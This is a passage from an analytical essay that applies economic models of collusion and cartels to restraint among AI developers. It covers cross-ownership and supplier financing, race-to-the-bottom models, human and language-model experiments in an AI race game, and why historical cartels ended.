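The evidence from elsewhere mostly favours their view. Benndorf and Odenkirchen (2021) had participants set prices in a laboratory market, with and without firms holding equal, non-controlling shares in each other. Participants who played the same partner repeatedly colluded more under cross-ownership. Prices also rose with cross-ownership among strangers who met only once, so part of the effect did not depend on fear of retaliation. Parker and Roller's *Collusive Conduct in Duopolies* studied the early American mobile phone industry,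 where regulators licensed two firms per area. It found that companies tended to collude more in one area if they had a joint venture in another.

### Suppliers that own their customers

Suppliers can also support restraint among themselves by buying their customers. *Do Vertical Mergers Facilitate Upstream Collusion?* (Nocke and White, 2005) models suppliers that sell the same input to several competing firms. A supplier that undercuts the others normally wins all of these firms' business. If a rival supplier has bought one of the firms, however, the undercutting supplier can't win that firm's business, because the firm would rather buy from its parent at cost. Nocke and White call this the outlets effect.

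The merger also makes the merged firm harder to punish. When the suppliers stop colluding, their customers make a profit, and the merged firm now keeps what its own customer earns. To stop it from deviating, the other suppliers must give it a larger market share.

Suppose two suppliers sell to four equal customers and divide a monopoly profit of 100. Without a merger, the critical discount factor is 0.50. One supplier then buys a customer that would earn 10 a round if collusion broke down. The other supplier can now earn at most 75 by deviating. Nocke and White's conditions give a new critical discount factor of about 0.45, with the merged firm taking 59% of the profit. They prove that the first merger in an industry always makes collusion among suppliers easier, because a customer's profit under competition is smaller than the profit rival suppliers could have made from its business before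 the merger closed it off.

Levenstein and Suslow (2022) add in *Vertical Mergers and Coordinated Effects* that vertical mergers can give colluding firms more ways to monitor, punish and exclude others. But this result concerns restraint between suppliers. For example, two chip makers that owned AI developers might find it easier to keep chip prices high, while the developers competed as hard as before.

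Ecer and Genc (2010) caution against applying Bernheim and Whinston's results to firms that compete at two levels of the same supply chain, such as petrol refining and petrol stations. Those markets depend on each other, so a price war in one changes what the other is worth.

### Rivalry that moves elsewhere

Firms that avoid competing on price may spend the extra profit competing in other ways. Fershtman and Muller (1986), in *Capital investments and price agreements in semicollusive markets*, examine firms that collude on price while competing in long-lived investments such as factories. Fershtman and Gandal (1994), in *Disadvantageous Semicollusion*, argue that an assessment of collusion has to include this non-price competition, which may cost the firms more than they gain from higher prices.

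Suppose restraint on prices gives two firms a joint profit of 20, which they divide in proportion to how much each spends on research. Each firm then spends 5, receives 10 and keeps 5, which is 1 more than it would earn by competing on price. If shares are instead proportional to spending raised to the power of 1.5, a small lead in spending brings a more than proportional gain, so each firm spends 7.5 and keeps only 2.5. Both would then earn more by competing on price, provided that price competition removed the reason for the extra spending.

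Buyers may benefit from firms' research, although they pay higher prices. In *Advantageous Semi‐Collusion*, Brod and Shivakumar (1999) modeled firms that learn from each other's research and found that restraint on output could leave firms and consumers both better off or both worse off.

If AI developers restrained themselves in one area, shifting their rivalry to another could defeat the purpose. Companies that delayed releases or limited training runs could still compete on research. If they limited research as well, they could still buy chips and data centres, which would let them move faster if they later abandoned restraint.

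Restraint can survive when rivalry moves elsewhere. Fershtman and Muller asked whether competition in investment would break an agreement on prices and found that, under a stricter definition of equilibrium, only stable agreements remained. Developers could similarly keep to agreed release dates for years while competing fiercely on everything else. Delaying releases reduces the harm that customers can do with a model, but not the risk from a model that a company uses internally.

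### Who supplies and finances the developers

The companies that supply AI developers with computing power are often also their investors and competitors. Anthropic's links are the best documented, because it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October, ahead of a planned stock market listing.

Anthropic's amended IPO filing commits it to pay at least $276.2 billion to three cloud companies, whether or not it uses the capacity they deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Amazon would hold 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7% after the listing, generally without voting rights (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*). Microsoft's main stake is in OpenAI. It held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after a restructuring in October 2025, though later funding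 rounds may have diluted this. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

| Company | Stakes in developers | Anthropic's minimum payments | Competes with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.7% of Anthropic | $121.3 billion | Developers, through its own models; Nvidia, through its own chips |
| Amazon | 14.7% of Anthropic | $110.0 billion | Nvidia, through its own chips |
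| Microsoft | About 27% of OpenAI (October 2025) | $44.9 billion | Other large clouds |
| Nvidia | Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic | Not among the three commitments | Google's and Amazon's chips |

Anthropic's financing rewards growth. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contracts Anthropic filed with its S-1. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and some of Amazon's money becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. Broadcom, which helps produce AI chips, accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of rent for equipment. The debt carries 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues it during a breach. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets and many of the prices, so outsiders cannot tell how much pressure the terms create.

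Purchase commitments can weaken restraint even if no supplier wants a race. Suppose racing requires extra computing power that costs 5 a round. The payoffs of 18 and 4 in the example are already net of this cost, and a firm that holds back avoids it and earns 10. If the firm has committed to pay for the computing power whether or not it races, holding back earns only 5. The critical discount factor then rises from 0.57 to 13/14, or about 0.93.

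The effect is smaller if the firm can use the capacity for something else. If it recovers 3 of the 5 by serving customers or renting the chips out, the threshold is 0.71. A developer could also use the chips for safety research, which would make a pause more useful but wouldn't help pay for them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and its available funds at $131 billion. Much of the $800 billion isn't due for years and depends on delivery, so the commitments make a long pause in Anthropic's growth expensive but don't force it to race now.

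### Nvidia and the large clouds

Nvidia sells chips to the large cloud companies, some of which design their own. It also backs their smaller competitors, the "neoclouds", which mainly rent out AI chips. Robbins (2026), in *Neoclouds Secure Record Funds as Nvidia’s Huang Says More Investment Is Required*, notes that Nvidia invests in some of the largest neoclouds and also sells them chips.

Nvidia and the cloud companies may have had an understanding to stay out of each other's markets, which then collapsed. On this account, the cloud companies kept their chips to themselves and Nvidia left the cloud business to them. Then Google's chips began to reach customers by other routes, and Nvidia responded by helping the cloud companies' competitors. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. That company has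 about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

Nvidia's interest in AI cloud providers, or neoclouds, is much larger than its shareholdings suggest. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* likens Nvidia to a central bank for companies that expand its market "beyond tech giants". Parekh explains that only about $7 billion of the total is direct investment. Up to $164.5 billion consists of guarantees and other commitments, such as promises to pay landlords if a tenant defaults or to buy unused capacity. Some agreements also give Nvidia a share of revenue above a threshold, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia’s Neocloud Deals Link Capacity Purchases to Revenue Sharing* (2026).

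But ordinary commercial motives explain all of this, even if there was no earlier restraint. A seller that depends on a few huge customers has good reason to help new ones grow, particularly if the huge customers are developing substitutes for its product. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC that neoclouds had trouble raising money despite strong demand. Google can earn money from Anthropic's demand for chips whatever Nvidia does.

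Evidence of restraint would have to show that Nvidia or a cloud company passed up a profitable move because it feared the other's response. The Northwest memo is evidence of that kind, but none of these reports on Nvidia contains anything similar. The timing and targets of Nvidia's deals could also help show whether they were retaliation. If they were, Nvidia would be expected to have mainly supported competitors of the clouds that sold chips most aggressively, and to have reduced its support when those clouds pulled back.

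An understanding between Nvidia and the cloud companies may never have been possible, either. Like the firm with the smaller home market in the earlier example, a cloud company might gain more by entering Nvidia's market than it would lose to the neoclouds, because selling AI chips is so profitable.

The neoclouds' troubles in October 2026 are also weak evidence of retaliation by anyone. Parekh reports that shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell by 15% to 20% in a week and that yields on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* attributes investors' worries to the companies' debts and untested businesses. Dina (2026) reports in *Huang* that Nvidia was meanwhile in talks to back another neocloud, Firmus, whose stock market flotation had failed. Those talks are at least as consistent with Nvidia protecting demand for its products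 as with a fight between Nvidia and the large clouds.

### Google and Anthropic

Google's Gemini models compete with Anthropic's Claude, but Google also owns part of Anthropic and rents it computing power. If Google counts 13.7% of Anthropic's profit as its own, its critical discount factor in the 10/18/4 example falls from 0.57 to 0.50. Anthropic's stays at 0.57, because the filings don't show that it owns a comparable part of Google. As in Gilo and colleagues' model, the one-sided stake does not make mutual restraint easier.

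Google and Anthropic show little sign of restraint toward each other. Both have kept releasing stronger models, in a market where the lead changes every few weeks. Google's investment gives it a return if Anthropic wins customers from Gemini, and its cloud business earns money from Anthropic's growth. Fortune (2026) expected Amazon and Google to be among the biggest winners from Anthropic's listing. These motives are enough to explain the partnership without assuming a wish to soften competition or to race through a proxy.

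A third developer, such as OpenAI, might still see Anthropic as Google's affiliate. If OpenAI and Google agreed to slow down but Anthropic did not, and used Google's chips, OpenAI could complain that Google was profiting from the race it had promised to avoid. Google could reply that its shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary votes, and that a company controlled by Anthropic's founders is set to hold 50.1% of the voting power. Both would be right, so rivals that wanted Google's restraint to be effective would have to settle in advance whether it covered the computing power Google rents out.

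### xAI and Anthropic

Anthropic also rents computing power from a direct competitor. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported contract with Elon Musk's xAI, disclosed in a SpaceX filing, worth $1.25 billion a month. The investment site inter.capital lists an agreement for capacity at xAI's Colossus data centre that is worth up to $45 billion and that either side can end with 90 days' notice. That sum equals three years at the reported monthly price.

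A developer that wanted to hold Anthropic back would not normally sell it computing power, so the contract is evidence against restraint between the two. xAI may earn more by renting out the capacity than by using it. But the exit clause would give xAI an unusual way to retaliate if Anthropic broke some future understanding. xAI could withdraw the capacity within about three months, though it would lose $1.25 billion a month until it found another customer or used the capacity itself.

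The same clause makes the contract a weak guarantee of good behaviour. xAI could also use it to gain a competitive advantage or to accept a higher offer from another customer, and Anthropic could not easily tell which reason was the real one. The clause would also let Anthropic stop paying for this computing power during a pause, which its minimum commitments to the three clouds would not allow.

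### Whether a supplier could police restraint

Cloud companies can see some things that rivals cannot, such as how many chips a customer uses and when. But heavy use may not mean training, and Anthropic divides its work among suppliers. Google would receive about 44% of the minimum payments to the three clouds, but only about 15% of Mowshowitz's total of roughly $800 billion. A developer could keep its largest training run with one supplier, and the others would see nothing unusual.

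Suppliers could pool what they know, but some of them compete with the developers they would be monitoring. A report from Google's cloud business about Anthropic's training runs would be valuable to Google's researchers. Anthropic would probably accept such monitoring only if the data went to an independent evaluator instead.

Besides cutting off computing power, suppliers can refuse further funding or stop selling a developer's models. Cloud companies' online marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Removing Claude from one of these marketplaces could hurt Anthropic within days.

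The threat is less credible because it would also hurt the supplier. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon through April 2036, or roughly $11 billion a year. Cutting Anthropic off for three months would cost Amazon almost $3 billion in revenue if no other customer took the capacity. Amazon's projected stake is worth about $142 billion at Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion, so a 2% fall in Anthropic's value would cost Amazon almost $3 billion more. If other developers were waiting for chips, Amazon could recover most of the lost revenue, but not the loss on its shares.

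A supplier that does cut off a developer may have motives unrelated to restraint. Shelegia and Spiegel (2024) list several studies in which partial ownership between suppliers and customers leads firms to shut out competitors. According to *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership*, a partial owner can have more or less reason to do this than a fully merged firm, depending on how easily it can extract profit from the company it partly owns. A cloud company with a stake in one developer might therefore punish that developer's rivals eagerly and overlook the developer's own deviations.

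Most suppliers also sell more during a race. Suppose a chip maker makes a profit of 12 a year if developers race and 6 if they hold back, and discounts the future at 10% a year. It prefers restraint only if a race adds more than about a 10% annual chance of a disaster that would end its business. If restraint reduced its profit only to 9, that threshold would fall to about 3.3%. A supplier might accept a slowdown more readily if customers kept buying chips to run existing models.

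Nvidia's guarantees to the neoclouds give it more reason to want demand to continue. If a pause left data centres empty, Nvidia could have to pay the rent on them as well as lose sales. Suppliers might favour some restraint if they feared that developers would overspend and default, but they would want limits on borrowing, which would not stop a developer with plenty of cash from racing.

Funding in instalments is the most practical starting point for a sanction, because an investor saves money by withholding the next instalment. Google and Amazon already release some of their money when Anthropic or its suppliers reach certain milestones. They could also require an outside evaluator to confirm that the developer is keeping to an agreed pace before they release more. This would work only if the developer depended on that money and the investors enforced the condition even when faster development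 would make their shares worth more.

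## The number of rivals, unequal positions and outsiders

A sanction protects restraint only if it deters every firm that could break the restraint. Deterrence becomes harder as the number of firms rises and they become less alike, and it is hardest with firms that never accepted the restraint.

### Why more firms make restraint harder

Each additional firm leaves the others a smaller share of the profit from restraint. For n equal firms that compete on price, the critical discount factor is 1 − 1/n, which rises with n. It also rises with n in the 10/18/4 example if the firms' combined profits stay at 20 under restraint and 8 under competition, while a lone deviator still earns 18.

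| Firms | Each firm's profit under restraint | Critical discount factor | Chance that all of a firm's rivals are willing | Chance of a false alarm in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 0.57 | 80% | 10% |
| 3 | 6.7 | 0.74 | 64% | 14% |
| 5 | 4 | 0.85 | 41% | 23% |
| 10 | 2 | 0.93 | 13% | 40% |

The last two columns assume that each firm has an 80% chance of being willing to hold back and a 5% chance per year of wrongly appearing to have deviated, independently of the others. Ten patient firms might therefore fail to maintain restraint because they doubt one another or keep retaliating by mistake.

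More rivals also make it harder to assign responsibility. If a deviator takes 12 customers from its only rival, the rival will notice, but if it takes three from each of four rivals, each may put the loss down to chance. Even a firm that recognizes the deviation may leave the cost of retaliating to the others. A general price cut would also punish innocent firms along with the guilty one.

In *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) studied laboratory markets in which groups of two to five participants repeatedly chose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes colluded. Groups of three tended to produce about the one-shot equilibrium quantity, while groups of four or five never colluded and sometimes produced much more than that. If AI developers behaved similarly, three or more of them would struggle to hold back just by watching one another. But a shared danger would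 give developers a further reason for restraint, and the participants faced none.

An extra firm occasionally helps sustain restraint by adding the capacity needed to make retaliation hurt. A third seller can do this in the earlier example, where each seller could serve 60 of 100 buyers.

### Why unequal firms make it harder

In another earlier example, one seller could serve all 100 buyers and its rival only 60. The larger seller would still earn 400 in a price war, so it would accept half the market only if its discount factor were at least 0.83. The smaller seller could keep the larger one in the arrangement by taking fewer customers. If they split the buyers 62.5 to 37.5, both would need a discount factor of 0.625, and any other split would raise the requirement for one of them. Two sellers with the same total capacity, each able to serve 80 buyers, would need only 0.50.

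Compte, Jenny and Rey (2002), in *Capacity Constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, derive the general rule. If no firm can serve more than the whole market, and the largest firm's rivals together could not serve all of it, the critical discount factor is the largest firm's share of total capacity, which here is 100/160. A merger can therefore make collusion harder if it makes the largest firm larger, even though fewer firms remain. They applied the model to Nestlé's purchase of Perrier in 1992, when Nestlé agreed to sell the Volvic mineral water source to its main rival, BSN. The sale made the two firms more equal, which may have made collusion easier.

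Unequal costs have a similar effect. Suppose both sellers could serve everyone, but one had a cost of 4 per unit and the other had no costs. The lower-cost seller could win a price war by charging just under 4, so it would again earn 400. To keep restraining its price, it would need a discount factor of at least 0.83 if it had half the market, or 0.625 with the best split.

Firms also differ in how much restraint they can accept. If one AI developer would wait six months for safety tests and another would run out of money after two, they can agree on two months at most. Sellers can compensate a reluctant firm by giving it some of their customers, but AI developers cannot easily hand over part of a technical lead.

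### The most reckless developer

In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, Polborn (2025) models firms that each decide how loosely to restrict a new technology. Looser limits make a firm's product stronger, but if any firm goes beyond an unknown threshold, a disaster hits everyone. The danger therefore depends only on the loosest limits. A firm with tighter limits weakens its own product without making anyone safer, so it loosens them until it matches the others.

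Let π be what a firm would gain by winning, as a multiple of what it would lose in a disaster, both compared with surviving but losing the contest. Let α measure how strongly the contest favours the stronger product. N firms can stay at a common level of restriction only if

α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ ε,

where ε is the percentage by which everyone's chance of survival falls if one firm loosens its limits by 1%. The π that matters is that of the firm most eager to win.

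If α is 1 and three firms all have a π of 0.1, they can stop at a point where loosening by another 1% would reduce the chance of survival by about 0.02%. If one of them has a π of 1 instead, all three continue at least until loosening by another 1% would reduce it by 0.17%, even though the other two still have a π of 0.1.

In the earlier case of two firms that disagreed about the danger, the lower estimate determined whether they could pace. Here the firms agree on the danger, and whether they can pace depends on the firm that values winning most. If α is large enough, so that a slight advantage almost decides the contest, every firm drops all restrictions, even if each cares far more about avoiding disaster than about winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, similarly find that races are usually more dangerous when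 small leads matter more.

### Whether an extra AI developer adds danger

Polborn also concludes that competition is most dangerous between two rivals when winning is worth little compared with disaster. With more rivals, a slightly stronger product is less likely to change who wins. The table gives the left side of the condition for an α of 1. A higher figure means firms accept more danger before they stop.

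| Value of winning (π) | 2 firms | 3 firms | 4 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.024 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.150 | 0.082 |
| 10 | 0.417 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.450 |

When winning is worth ten times the loss from disaster, the figure peaks at four firms. The table also holds the most eager firm's π fixed, but a newcomer might be more eager than all the existing firms. A crowded field could then be more dangerous even where the formula implies it is safer.

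*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, which Polborn wrote with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, reaches the opposite conclusion about the number of rivals. When more firms share the same total of computing power and other resources, each devotes a larger fraction to speed and a smaller one to safety, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

Above a critical number, firms race even at an expected loss. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that this is because a firm that leaves the race still suffers any catastrophe its rivals cause, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. Below the critical number, extra resources can reduce the danger because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster, but above it they increase the danger.

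In this model, a firm benefits from committing to go slowly when its rivals believe it, because they then slow down too. Every firm can end up better off. A government project that put safety ahead of speed could have a similar effect on private firms.

Gan is less optimistic about a lone commitment, because rivals in that model slow only part of the way. Gan also finds that if the total danger at a given research effort stays the same, each developer races harder as the number of developers grows, because each takes into account a smaller share of the danger it creates. If every additional developer instead adds its own full hazard, each may slow down somewhat, but total danger still rises in Gan's calibrated cases.

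The models differ mainly on whether another developer adds danger. In Polborn's first model, it does so only if it has the loosest limits. AI developers train separate systems and can have separate accidents, so the models in which more firms mean more danger seem closer to their situation. This favours having fewer developers where restraint protects the public, but having fewer would also make it easier for them to keep prices high.

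### Buying a laggard's restraint

A leading firm that cannot hand over customers might offer technology instead. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) studies this exchange between two states. Its precedent is the civilian nuclear help that countries receive for giving up nuclear weapons.

In every period, each state decides whether to do AI research. Research may produce a discovery, but it may also cause a failure that harms both states. The first state to accumulate enough discoveries reaches transformative AI and gains a lasting advantage, but neither state knows in advance how many it needs. Under the proposed deal, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it passes an older one to the laggard, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, both race.

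The laggard gets useful technology without paying for research. The leader can expect to finish first, and both suffer fewer failures because only one of them is experimenting. But in one numerical example with high stakes, the deal works only at a single distance:

- **One discovery apart:** the laggard refuses because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader.
- **Two apart:** both prefer the deal to a race.
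- **Three or more apart:** the leader refuses because it will probably win anyway and would rather keep its discoveries.

In other cases, a larger gap always helps. If ordinary AI advances bring little benefit, a distant laggard gives up without a deal. If failures are harmful enough, even a leader far ahead will share technology to stop the laggard from causing them. If ordinary advances are very valuable, both states race however large the gap is.

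Sharing technology can maintain restraint between a leader and a laggard where regular payments fail. Payments would let the leader pull so far ahead that it no longer had to fear the laggard and could stop paying. The laggard would expect this and reject the offer. Sharing discoveries keeps the laggard close enough to threaten a new race, and the deal can last even if neither firm can monitor the other perfectly.

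Leading AI companies could try the same exchange by licensing older models to a smaller developer that agreed not to train at the frontier. But the licences would keep that developer close behind, leaving the leaders less time to respond if it broke the deal. The leading companies may also be too close to one another for such a bargain, like the two states one discovery apart.

### How people play an AI race

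Experiments can test whether people respond to their position in a race as these models assume. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han adapted a game from *To regulate or not* (2019), which models the race for AI supremacy. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them.

Participants played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, both chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They also earned points in each round:

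| | Rival safe | Rival unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player safe** | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| **Player unsafe** | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each. But a winner or tied player, and only they, could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

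From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. They added the 10% treatment later. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict unsafe choices.

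The rival's last move mattered far more. In one of Fernández Domingos and Han's statistical models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. The evidence on falling behind is weaker, despite the paper's title. After a round in which both players chose safely, each step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This estimate was barely significant, and it lost significance when the analysis left out first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being further behind was to lower the odds instead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them.

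### When mutual safety is stable

The payoffs show how large the risk must be before safety can last. Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who are always safe each expect 50 + 9 = 59 points. If one switches to unsafe development throughout, it wins 100 points plus 9 × 2.4, or 121.6 in total, unless it suffers a setback. With a maximum risk of p, mutual safety is stable if

59 ≥ 121.6(1 − p), or p ≥ 0.515.

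Two players who are always unsafe each expect to earn 68(1 − p). If one switches to safety, it loses the race and earns only 9 × 0.6 = 5.4, so mutual unsafety is stable up to a p of about 0.921. Between the two thresholds, mutual safety and mutual unsafety are both stable, as in an assurance problem. Both players do better under mutual safety once p exceeds 0.132. The 10% treatment was therefore not a dilemma, because both players could expect to earn more if both were unsafe.

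These thresholds assume that players choose one strategy for the whole race. A player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards finishes half a step ahead of a rival who is always safe. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that player has only a 10% chance of a setback and expects about 99 points instead of 59. Unconditional safety is therefore never stable in the study's fuller analysis, which adds two strategies that copy the rival's last move. At a maximum risk of 90%, the only stable strategy of the four is to start safe and then copy the rival.

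### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the race and compared them with the human participants. Each model produced 60 sequences of play. The table shows the average share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds.

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
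| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73% to 83% |

The averages combine different ways of playing. Claude Opus 5 made unsafe choices almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People varied far more, and together they showed all 11 patterns of play that Pham and colleagues identified. GPT-5-nano followed three mostly safe patterns in 95% of its races.

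Instructions could outweigh the incentives. Describing a model's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models tested this way. If a company delegated competitive decisions to an AI system, the company's restraint might therefore depend on a sentence in the system's instructions.

In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 16%, 27% and 22% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model became steadily less safe as the number of players grew, but the payoffs also changed with group size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adding players. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development in 33% of decisions when it was last and 20% when it led or shared the lead.

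It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. They did not report the same test for the seven models in the table.

Neither experiment includes shared danger, which is the largest omission for AI developers. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, and a player could avoid it by finishing second. Players could also see every move their rival made, could not talk to each other and, in the human experiment, never faced a third competitor.

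### Entrants and firms that never joined

An outsider can ruin restraint without breaking any understanding. Suppose that in the 10/18/4 example, an outsider takes customers from the two firms only while both hold back. If each firm loses 2 a round, the critical discount factor rises from 0.57 to 0.71. If each loses 4, it rises to 0.86. If each loses 6, restraint earns no more than competition, so it fails however patient the firms are.

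The firms could invite the outsider to join, but it may earn more by staying out. They could threaten to compete until it joins, but carrying out the threat would lose them the profits from restraint. Restraint also attracts entrants, because high prices make a market worth entering and a frontier that advances slowly is easier for a newcomer to reach.

A cartel can usually ignore an outsider too small to serve many customers. Developers holding back a dangerous technology may not be able to ignore a small outsider, because one small laboratory could cause a disaster. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The paper warns that the developers least concerned with safety may finish first. Most of these programmes probably lack the computing power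 to compete at the frontier, so the count is a poor guide to how many could undermine restraint.

### Do outsiders make restraint pointless?

American developers often argue that if they slow down, Chinese laboratories will build the same systems anyway. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" in a 2024 passage quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He worried that no restraint would be stable in a close race, since either side could break out and win.

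Firms can still prefer mutual restraint when outsiders add danger. In the pacing model, with a hazard of 0.9 from racing, two firms each earn 0.400 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. If an outsider adds a constant hazard of 0.5 whatever they do, these values fall to 0.333 and 0.294. The firms still prefer to pace, because doing so avoids the danger they would add by racing. The argument against restraint becomes much stronger if the outsider would overtake them, take their profits and then set the pace itself.

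How long the developers can slow down therefore depends on their lead. Epoch AI's estimate of the Chinese lag, mentioned earlier, averages seven months and ranges from four to 14. If outsiders continue at full speed and the lead is measured in months of full-speed progress, the leaders could use it as follows:

| Leaders' speed | Time until a 4-month lead is gone | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
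| Full stop | 4 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| Half speed | 8 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 80% of full speed | 20 months | 35 months | 70 months |

Outsiders that depend on copying would take longer to catch up. But the estimate compares released models, so it may misstate the gap between the systems each side uses internally.

A lead of a few months could be valuable if used at the right time. In Gan's calibration, three-quarters of the danger in an 18-month race falls in the last three months. Halving the share of computing power devoted to capability research from the start would delay the finish by only about four months, less than China's average lag. Slowing down only in the dangerous period would use a limited lead better, but each developer would then be close to the finish and most tempted to race.

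Several American companies share the seven-month lead over Chinese laboratories. The top position among them changes every few weeks, so a company that slows down alone will fall behind its American rivals long before a Chinese laboratory catches up. The lead gives the leading developers time for restraint, but they can use it only if they hold back together.

A distant laggard may also be less reckless than the argument assumes. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if the rivalry is only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, a state that is behind will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. This gives the leaders a reason to avoid both a close race and an openly hostile one.

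### Open-weight developers and newcomers

Makers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so others can run and modify the models. This makes their restraint unusually hard to restore, because a company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers but cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. Each release also gives newcomers a better starting point and raises the standard that the leading developers must exceed to keep their customers.

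Openness could in principle have the opposite effect. In Gan's model, if every developer published all its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, so there would be no prize for racing. Each developer's research would advance everyone's systems, so that developer would bear all the danger it added. The developers would slow to the pace a common rule would set. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and help foreign rivals. An open-weight release usually falls even further short of full publication, since the parameters alone don't reveal how the developer trained the model. As long as some developers publish while others keep their best methods secret, the secretive ones can still win the race.

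Newcomers are easier to stop before they reach the frontier than afterwards, because they need large amounts of computing power and money from a few suppliers. The leading developers would welcome those suppliers turning newcomers away, whether the purpose was safety or higher prices. An independent body could instead set the conditions for access and apply them equally to the companies already at the frontier.

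## What ended real cartels

In economists' case studies, entry by outsiders and disputes over terms ended far more cartels than cheating did. Theorists have concentrated on cheating because a firm that gains by cheating will cheat unless something stops it. Firms that formed lasting cartels had usually found a way to prevent it. But these firms could meet, talk and compare records, and economists know about many of these cartels only because the authorities caught them.

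### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed earlier research and found average cartel lifetimes of 3.7 to 10 years, depending on the sample. Many cartels collapsed within a year, others lasted five to ten years, and some lasted decades. In the survey's own case studies, covering 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries, the median lifetime was six years and the mean was 14. The mean is higher partly because De Beers' diamond cartel went a century before its first breakdown.

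More recent cartels show a similar spread. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had successfully prosecuted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven and a range from one year to 29. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) found that 490 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013 lasted an average of 6.15 years.

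Even the members may not know when a cartel ended. Makers of organic peroxides fell out around 1992 and later resumed cooperation. Two of them told the European Commission that one cartel had ended and another had begun, while a third said a single agreement had worked badly during that period. Members can also keep meeting long after their cartel has stopped affecting prices.

### Causes of breakdown

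The table compares the case studies in the 2006 survey with the 81 prosecuted cartels. The case-study shares don't add up to 100%, partly because some of the original researchers gave no cause.

| Main cause | Case studies | Cartels prosecuted since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry or growth of outsiders | Just over a third | 9% |
| Disagreement over terms | About a quarter | No separate category |
| War | 15% | No separate category |
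| Legal action, without a voluntary confession | Just over 10%, all legal action | 60% |
| A member's confession in return for leniency | No separate category | 21% |
| Cheating | Under 10% | 7% |
| Unknown | Not given | 2% |

Firms outside a cartel can destroy it quickly. Chinese producers raised their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993, and the members of the vitamin B6 cartel abandoned it in 1994.

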